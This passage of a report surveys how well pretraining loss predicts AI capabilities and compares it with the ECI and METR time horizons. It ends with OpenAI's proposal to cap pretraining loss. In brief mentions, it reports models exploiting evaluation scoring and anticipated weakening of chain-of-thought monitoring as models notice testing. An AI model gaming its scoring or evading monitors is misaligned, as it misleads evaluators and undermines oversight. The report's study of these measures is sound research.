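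Even a real threshold is hard to use in practice. The figure of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text and one tokenizer, and a model trained on other data could reach the same point at a different loss. Nobody can find the threshold for a task until some model has crossed it, so a smooth loss curve can't be used to predict when such an ability will appear. Du and colleagues say that further thresholds may or may not exist at lower losses.

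### Forecasting scores from the training budget

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. The usual method has two stages. It predicts the loss, or a similar measure, from the amount of computation, and then predicts the benchmark score from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, tried leaving out the loss. If $Q$ is the share of correct answers, after a correction for guessing, and $C$ is the computation used in training, their formula is

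$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If, for example, ten times as much computation halves the left-hand side, each such step replaces $Q$ by its square root. A score of 6 percent would then become 25, 50, 71 and 84 percent over four steps. Progress looks slow at first, then fast, then slow again, although a single rule governs all of it.

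Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 points on average and by 5.6 points at most, on a set of school mathematics problems. In their comparison of methods, the direct forecast had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The two-stage versions often fitted the existing data better but extrapolated worse, because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

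A developer forecasting its own next model may therefore do better without the loss. The loss is still informative, since the intermediate measures correlated strongly with accuracy. Outsiders would also find the direct method hard to use, because it requires a series of smaller models trained with the same recipe.

The method does not predict the threshold at which an ability first appears. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the formula describes how an ability grows once it has appeared. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on eight benchmarks still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. The same amount of training compute can therefore produce quite different abilities, depending on the training data.

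### Why averages are easier to predict

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports a much less favourable result. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated, or showed no trend.

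The earlier study had reported that loss predicted performance well. Both findings can be true because, as *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) points out, the earlier claim was about an average over many carefully selected tasks. Suppose each task score differs from the general trend by about 8 points for reasons specific to that task, such as its wording or a topic that one training set happened to cover well. Over 16 tasks, these differences largely cancel, and the average is off by only about 2 points. The loss is itself an average over millions of tokens that call on many different skills, so it naturally predicts another broad average best. A large improvement in a skill that affects few tokens hardly changes the loss.

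Averaging removes only independent errors. If a developer leaves most of the code out of the training data, all the coding scores will fall, and averaging in more coding benchmarks won't correct for that.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also show that the choice of test text can reverse a conclusion. They used a set of questions about conversations to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The models and their answers stayed the same, but at a given loss, one collection seemed to produce better models when they measured loss on C4, and the other did when they measured it on program code.

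The 39 percent figure is not necessarily a property of language models in general. One common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another. A reading test showed no trend in a study whose models had nearly equal losses, but a clear trend in a study with a wider range of losses. Better measurement would probably make some of the irregular tasks predictable. Even so, evaluators have little reason to assume that a task is predictable if they haven't checked it.

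### Low perplexity with wrong answers

The evidence so far is statistical, and a correlation allows for exceptions. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that for a common class of language models some exceptions are unavoidable. Their example is a task in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to copy it. The argument goes as follows:

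1. Suppose that the model copies some very long string correctly and with high confidence.
2. Change one bit of that string. In models of this class, one change in a long enough input hardly affects the output probabilities.
3. The model therefore still produces the original string, which is now wrong in one place.
4. The perplexity hardly registers the error, because it averages one large surprise with a great many tiny ones.

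For example, a model copying a 1,000-bit string might give a probability of 0.999 to each correct bit except the changed one, which gets 0.001. Its average loss would be about 0.008 nats per bit, a perplexity of 1.008. The copy would be wrong even though the perplexity is nearly perfect. Experiments with a small model and with Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, although Gemma's results were noisy.

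The proof shows that such strings exist but not that they are common, so it does not undermine the correlations across large bodies of text. It still matters for long tasks in which one mistake causes the whole task to fail. A 1,000-token program may fail because of a single wrong token, and an average over all the tokens is a poor way to detect that error.

Loss also depends on a model's confidence, so a more accurate model can have a higher loss. Suppose that one model answers yes-or-no questions with 80 percent accuracy and always gives its answer a probability of 80 percent. Its loss is 0.50 nats. Another model is right 90 percent of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9 percent. Its loss is 0.69 nats, about the same as for a model that gives both answers equal probability, because each confident mistake adds so much to its loss. Choosing the model with the lower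 loss may be right if the evaluator cares about well-judged confidence, but it is wrong if only the number of correct answers matters.

Veličković and colleagues looked for this effect in a small model that they trained to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They compared versions saved at different points in training. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, the correlation between log-perplexity and a measure of accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits it was +0.31, so versions with higher perplexity tended to be slightly more accurate. The most accurate version on long strings had one of the worst perplexities. This is a toy problem known to be difficult for language models, but it clearly shows that a strong correlation can disappear when the test data differ from the training data.

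### Models trained in different ways

Du and colleagues found that models with equal losses have equal abilities if their training is otherwise the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a broader version of this finding, which it credits to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025). In this version, models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size, architecture, tokenizer or training settings differ.

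One exception is that a base model with lower loss can do worse after further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every training step. They then trained each base model further on reasoning tasks. In one group of one-billion-parameter models, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.609. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but after further training both models did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks than the model trained at 0.1. The base model trained at 1.0 had a perplexity about 10 percent higher than the one trained at 0.1, a much larger difference than measurement noise would explain.

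Lower loss still tended to go with better results in these experiments, but in three of the five groups of models, at least one model with higher loss outperformed one with lower loss. The groups had at most ten models each, and the largest models had 4 billion parameters, so the effect may be different at the frontier. Han and colleagues suggest that for very large models, the benefit of lower loss may outweigh that of being easier to retrain.

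Differences in data are probably more important. The general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues compared came from a short period when most developers trained on as much web text as they could afford. A larger budget improved both compression and benchmark scores, which could produce a strong correlation even if improving compression by some other means did not raise scores. A developer who replaces ordinary web pages with worked mathematics problems may get a model that predicts web pages worse but solves more problems. The coding results suggest that this shift has already begun, since the correlation disappeared among newer models until Xuyang and colleagues changed the test and retrained every model to answer in the same way.

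### Reasoning models

Huang and colleagues excluded post-trained models, partly because they shared the then-common view that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and changes little afterwards. That view is much harder to defend now that developers use large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 illustrates.

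Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, examined whether pretraining loss still predicts ability after reinforcement learning. They used chess because every stage is cheap and the best move is known. Their models learned to predict moves in human games, then learned from examples to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally practised on puzzles with a reward for each complete solution. The results fit a formula with two parts:

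$$\text{score} = f(L) + g\cdot\log_{10}\frac{C_{RL}}{C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $C_{RL}$ is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in $C_{RL}$ adds $g$ points, and $g$ is larger for models pretrained on more data.

Among models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted their ranking on the puzzles almost perfectly. The rank correlation between loss and puzzle score was −0.93 with little reinforcement learning and −0.99 with a lot. The pattern was similar in mathematics across 14 pretraining checkpoints of a language model with a billion parameters. Pretraining loss therefore still matters after reinforcement learning, which even strengthened the relationship in these experiments.

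But the loss supplies only the first part of the formula. Two systems built on the same base model have the same $L$, and the one with more reinforcement learning can score much higher. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning grows with the total compute budget, in one case from 5 to 32 percent. If frontier developers also increase this share as their budgets grow, pretraining loss will fail to capture a growing part of a model's ability. All the models in each experiment also had the same post-training recipe, whereas rival developers use different recipes and keep them secret.

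Testing the base model on the task itself may predict the result more directly. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gave base models several attempts at each problem and counted the problems they solved at least once. Models that solved more problems this way generally also solved more after reinforcement learning. Unlike measuring loss, this method requires a set of problems, but it tests the ability the evaluator wants to know about.

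### What a new loss figure supports

If a developer reports a lower loss for a new base model than for earlier models trained on the same data with the same recipe, and the test text has not changed, an evaluator can expect the new model to have a higher average score on a broad set of tasks. The evaluator can roughly estimate the increase from the earlier models' results.

To estimate the scores of base models from different developers, the evaluator needs fresh text suited to the area of interest and a common unit such as bits per byte. The estimate will be rough. If a line like that of Huang and colleagues predicts an average score of 60 percent, the actual score would usually fall between about 54 and 66, provided that the new model resembles those used to fit the line, which the 2026 frontier models may not. The published lines were also fitted to old benchmarks. Models had already passed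 80 percent on one of them in 2024, so the evaluator would have to fit a new line to harder tasks.

The loss of a post-trained system's base model indicates only that the system would probably do better than one with a weaker base and the same post-training. If the loss is unchanged from the previous system's base model, that is not evidence that the new finished system is no more capable.

A model's loss alone is weak evidence of whether it has a specific ability, such as finding flaws in software. The ability may improve irregularly as loss falls, the loss at which it appears may be unknown, and the developer may have trained for it separately. A lower loss makes the ability somewhat more likely, but only a test of that ability can show whether the model has it.

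## What evaluators use, and why compression measures are rare

Task-based benchmarks are easy to understand, but they stop being useful once they saturate, as ARC-AGI-2 nearly has. Two widely used measures are meant to stay useful longer than any single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number, and the time horizon expresses a model's success on tasks in terms of how long those tasks take people.

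### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the index, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* presents as a single scale for comparing models over time. The method comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists use to score exams in which candidates answer different questions. Each model has an ability, each benchmark has a difficulty, and a computer looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index built from individual mathematics questions:

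$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves question } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The ECI has whole benchmarks in place of questions, so the prediction is the share of a benchmark that a model solves. A model whose ability equals the difficulty solves half. For two invented benchmarks with $a = 0.2$, the predicted scores are:

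| Model's ability | Benchmark of difficulty 140 | Benchmark of difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88% |

Going from 150 to 160 on the index adds 38 points on the harder benchmark but only 10 on the easier one. A nearly saturated benchmark therefore reveals little about the strongest models, and the index keeps working only if people keep adding harder tests. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as their sets of tests overlap enough to link them, so GPT-4 from 2023 can appear on the same scale as models from 2026.

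Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 with a score of 162.5. The highest score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Small differences in score mean little, since they can reverse. Epoch AI had earlier scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, but by September their scores were 153.1 and 153.3, presumably because new benchmark results had changed the fit.

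### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, though for some tasks it has only estimates.
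2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools, and software checks the results.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which it crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, and $k$ is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With $k=1$, doubling the length halves the odds of success. A model with a horizon of 12 hours would then succeed in 80 percent of attempts at 3-hour tasks and 20 percent of attempts at 48-hour tasks. This is the same curve as in Epoch's formula, except that a task's difficulty is now the logarithm of the time it takes a person.

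A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, not how long a model works unattended. The model is usually much faster. The professionals start without any background on the task, so METR compares them to new hires. Someone who already knew the code would often need less time.

The two measures don't always agree about the same models:

| Model | Released | ECI, with 90% interval | 50% time horizon |
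|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | about 5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | about 12 h |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same score on the index, but Opus 4.5's time horizon is about twice as long. The margins of error are wide, and METR's tasks cover a narrower range of work than Epoch's benchmarks.

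METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or about 3.6-fold growth a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, and puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. The trend is more certain than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

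### Why the tasks are running out

METR (2026) noted in February that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes most of them, its 50 percent point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, where few results constrain the curve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The method of analysis also matters more near the limit. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

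Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. To time a one-month task properly, an evaluator would have to pay several experts for a month each, and some of them would fail.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and they say in the title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

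Software cannot check the answers to such tasks, so experts have to judge the work, and they may disagree. Evaluators who use only checkable tasks avoid this problem but tend to overstate what models can do on other tasks, because developers can train models on checkable tasks by reinforcement learning. For example, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

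Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap must come from the extrapolation and the different tasks, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. But the gap is a good reason not to read a one-week horizon as the ability to do a typical week of someone's job.

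### Compression on the same criteria

The strongest compression measure for this comparison is a base model's loss on text written after its release, in bits per byte:

| | ECI | Time horizon | Bits per byte on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A point on a scale fixed by two models | Human working time | Length of a compressed file |
| Room for better models | Needs harder benchmarks | Needs longer tasks | Down to the entropy of the text, which nobody knows |
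| Training on the test | Possible with public benchmarks | Harder with private tasks | No memorised answers, though training on similar text helps |
| Cost of testing a model | Many benchmark runs, some already published | About 1,000 runs over one to two weeks | One pass through the text |
| Tools and long tasks | Only if the benchmarks include them | Yes | No |
| Use in a decision | Speed of general progress | Ability to work autonomously | Indirect |

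Loss is by far the cheapest to measure. A megabyte of English is about 250,000 tokens, so at $10 per million tokens, processing it with a model would cost $2.50. The result is also precise. If a model solves half of 200 tasks, the standard error of its score is 3.5 percentage points. If its loss per token has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard error of its average loss on a megabyte is about 0.004 nats, treating the tokens as independent. Evaluators also don't have to write new questions, because they can use newly published text.

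That precision applies to how well the model predicts text. To learn what the model can do, an evaluator has to convert the loss into a task score, and this conversion is imprecise even for base models and more so for post-trained systems with tools. Much of the acceleration Epoch found since 2024 coincides with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which is one reason loss and the ECI can show different trends.

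Time horizons have the most meaningful unit of the three measures. With the reservations above, "tasks that take an expert a week" is of some use to someone deciding whether a model could carry out a cyberattack unaided, while "0.58 bits per byte" is of very little use.

### No capability scale has natural steps

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no good y-axis for a chart of AI capability. On a thermometer, each extra degree means the same increase in temperature. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but an extra point may be a trivial gain on one part of the scale and an enormous one on another. If Lewis is right, charts can show which model is better but not whether progress is speeding up.

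For example, suppose ability doubles with every 10 points on the ECI. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1 unit of ability, GPT-5 has 4 and Claude Fable 5 has about 9.5. The step from Sonnet to GPT-5 is larger than the step from GPT-5 to Fable 5 on the index (20 points compared with 12.5), but smaller on the new scale (3 units compared with 5.5). Converting the benchmark difficulties in the same way and adjusting the formula to match leaves every predicted score unchanged, so benchmark results cannot show which scale is right.

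Equal multiples of human working time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI models, although working time looks like a more natural scale. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

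Loss has the same problem. A bit is the same unit of file length everywhere on the scale, but each bit saved need not add the same amount of ability. Of the two coding studies described earlier, one fitted a straight line to the relationship and the other a logarithmic curve. The spacing between models' scores also depends on how a developer reports loss. Losses of 3, 2 and 1 nats are equally spaced, but the corresponding perplexities are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7.

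The choice of scale matters when a decision depends on the speed of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that applies when overall capability progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Whether the rate has doubled depends on the scale. The ECI's growth rate more than doubled, from 6 to 14 points a year, but the same progress would be steady on a suitably stretched scale.

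General measures can still be useful despite this argument, which doesn't affect rankings or thresholds defined by something observable, such as completing a particular attack. A company can also commit to a scale in advance, as long as everyone understands that "twice as fast" means twice as fast on that scale. Loss would work about as well as an index for this purpose, but there is no reason to consider it the true scale.

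### Practical obstacles

Evaluators seldom explain why they leave compression out, so the reasons given here are partly inferred. The most obvious is limited access to token probabilities. AI companies mainly sell post-trained models through online services, which return text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Those probabilities are not enough to calculate loss, because the unlikely tokens they omit add the most to it when they occur. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about 10 bits, as much as a hundred tokens at 0.1 bits each.

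Companies have a security reason to withhold full probabilities. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the probabilities available from OpenAI's service to reconstruct the final layer of two of its smaller models for less than $20.

Competition also discourages companies from publishing loss figures, because a figure for a public text would help rivals estimate how far a company's pretraining had advanced. When OpenAI published a loss curve for GPT-4 in 2023, it used its own private code as the test text and gave the training compute only relative to GPT-4's. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That evidence was other kinds of data, but the same concern would apply to loss figures.

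Better access could remove both obstacles. A developer could run its base model on a text supplied by the evaluator and return only the total number of bits, which would reveal far less about the model's weights than full probabilities. Each test would need a new text, because the developer would have seen the previous one. An evaluator working inside the company could check the calculation and report only whether the loss had passed an agreed level, so that rivals would not learn the exact loss.

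### Obstacles that access would not remove

But limited access cannot be the whole explanation. Epoch's index includes many models with public weights, and for some of them, such as Meta's early Llama models, anyone can calculate the loss. Epoch still ranks them by their benchmark results. Program-writing tests like the one by Yoran and colleagues are also rare in frontier evaluations, even though they work with any model that can answer a question and don't require base models or probabilities.

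The more important reason is probably that developers' safety frameworks mostly concern specific harms, which a general score does not measure. Anthropic's threshold for overall progress is an exception, and companies could add similar thresholds.

Universal intelligence also cannot be computed, and its rankings depend on the reference machine. Loss can be computed, and once evaluators agree on a text, it avoids much of the second problem. Its remaining theoretical weakness is that predicting text is only loosely connected to completing a particular task. Full access to the weights would let evaluators measure this connection for current models but would not strengthen it.

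## Using pretraining loss to set limits on frontier development

AI companies had rarely published loss figures before 22 November 2026, when OpenAI released figures for its base models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the release in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that companies use such figures to agree on limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which presented Anthropic's own loss curve and raised several objections.

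### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki thinks developers mostly train a compressor on a very large body of data and then harness the resulting intelligence, rather than building AI abilities one by one. He therefore considers progress in compression the key to understanding progress in AI. He acknowledges that the figures help OpenAI's competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

OpenAI reports *log-perplexity*, the loss per token in nats, on a fixed sample of its own code. The company has long relied on this kind of text because it is not on the internet. Its code is kept in a monorepo, a single store for all of a company's code, and *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on remarks by the team behind that model, records their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss".

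*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart), reports that on this text GPT-4o has a log-perplexity of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November has 0.732. David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) reproduces the central paragraph of Pachocki's proposal, in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, although he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A value of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, or one bit per token, but this has no special meaning because a different tokenizer or sample of code would give another number.

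Pachocki also expects models at that level to be harder to supervise. Developers now depend heavily on *chain-of-thought monitors*, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects this monitoring to become less reliable and models to become more aware that someone is testing or training them.

His remedy is a set of *common limits*, based on perplexity and other measurements. In outline, they would work like this:

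1. Developers agree on a measurement and on a level that no model may cross for now.
2. They also agree on what has to be achieved before anyone crosses it. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.
3. Each developer measures its base models and keeps them above the agreed loss.
4. Once the milestone is reached, developers move on to the next limit and the next milestone.

A developer would normally know in advance that a large training run would reach a limit, because it can forecast the run's loss from smaller ones. Pachocki adds that the measure works regardless of how much of the development process AI has taken over. The proposal leaves many questions open, including who would check the measurements. Soon after it was published, several OpenAI employees said it was not yet a specific rule.

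*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, collects early reactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the article the company's most important publication in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for tracking progress and setting limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. This objection matters for the choice of level because the window of 0.68 to 0.70 was extrapolated from recent progress, and nobody has identified a particular danger that begins there.

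### Loss compared with computing power

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use training computation to decide which models count as frontier models. Both set the threshold at $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and developers who cross it take on safety obligations but can still train the model. A loss limit would instead apply to pretraining loss, and developers would not be allowed to train a model past it.

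A cap on pretraining loss, unlike a cap on computation, does not weaken as pretraining methods improve, because it limits the result of training rather than an input. If a new method halved the computation needed to reach any given loss, developers capped at $10^{26}$ operations could train a model that would previously have needed $2 \times 10^{26}$. Under a cap on loss, they would reach the same limit as before with half the computation, and would still have to stop there.

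The effect is already large. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, many of them far less, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. This would cover more models, but better algorithms would eventually erode it in the same way.

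Limits based on computing power have advantages, though. Outsiders can estimate computing power from a company's chips and electricity use, but they have to trust a reported loss figure unless someone inside the company checks it. A count of operations can also include reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not cover. And a cap on all of a company's computing would slow its research as well as its largest training runs. Kaplan himself says that computing may still be the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

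Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, prefers compute caps partly because a rule that restricts only the models a company may create lets the company keep finding better training methods. A loss limit still holds when algorithms improve, but it does not slow their discovery, so capabilities could jump as soon as the limit is lifted or collapses.

An older criticism of compute thresholds also applies to loss. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments had based their laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. It also cited growing evidence that gains from scaling up pretraining might be stalling. OpenAI's new figures are strong evidence against a stall, but they do not weaken the criticism about reasoning. A rule based on pretraining loss would depend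 even more on pretraining than the rules Caputo criticised.

### The fall in loss since early 2026

Two days after OpenAI released its figures, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the results, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

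How soon OpenAI would reach Pachocki's window depends heavily on which rate continues. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732:

| Annual fall in log-perplexity | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156, the rate since February 2026 | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 0.022, the earlier rate | 17 months | 28 months |

The new rate is based on only a few models released within a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later put the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

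One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before the break. OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary research, and then used computing power that had grown in the meantime. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months that gw infers between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for another.

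The earlier models support this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which reached 0.876, about the same as GPT-5.5 a year later. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.07 a year, less than half the rate since February. So at least part of the sudden break occurred because OpenAI had long built mostly on bases weaker than the best it had trained.

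If gw is right, the fast rate may not last once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements. But a lasting acceleration is also possible, perhaps because AI now does more of the research. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the new models lie on the earlier models' line, larger training runs explain the improvement. If their loss is below that line, OpenAI's methods or data must have improved too.

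### Whether the break is an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. One possible source of such an artefact is the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss looks too high compared with GPT-4's. With 5 percent fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 in GPT-4's units.

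Such an error would hide progress made before 2024, making the later acceleration look larger than it was. It would not explain the large fall in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra unless another tokenizer change had the opposite effect.

Ord also pointed out that the test text is code, and that developers now train their models more heavily on code. This could make loss on code fall much faster than loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined this for models with public weights, using samples of web text, code and miscellaneous data written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main result changed little with the kind he used. This gives some reassurance about using code as a test text, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's curve, because OpenAI may have changed its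 training data more than those developers did.

OpenAI also says its sample of held-out code is small. Much of the random error should cancel when every model is tested on the same text, but a small sample can still favour a model that happens to have learned the relevant programming tools. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, which is reasonable given how large the break is. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the same curve in bits per byte for several kinds of text.

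### Why capability indexes show no matching break

If base models suddenly began to improve several times as fast, their task scores should accelerate too. Yet neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens to work on a problem.

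On benchmarks, a finished model can write out long reasoning, check its work and try again. If it gets better at this, its scores rise even when the base model's loss does not change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better base models added 2 points to a capability index in 2025 and better use of reasoning added 12. If they added 9 and 5 points in 2026, the index would rise by 14 points in both years, even though base models improved much faster in the second.

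The timing of earlier breaks fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist finds that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models accelerated similarly in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this was because Anthropic made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

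METR's researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than METR's full reports. They could test it by having the models answer tasks immediately, without writing any reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, scores on those tasks should rise faster from early 2026. OpenAI has reported that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls, which gives the hypothesis some support but does not show when the change happened.

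### Anthropic's curve

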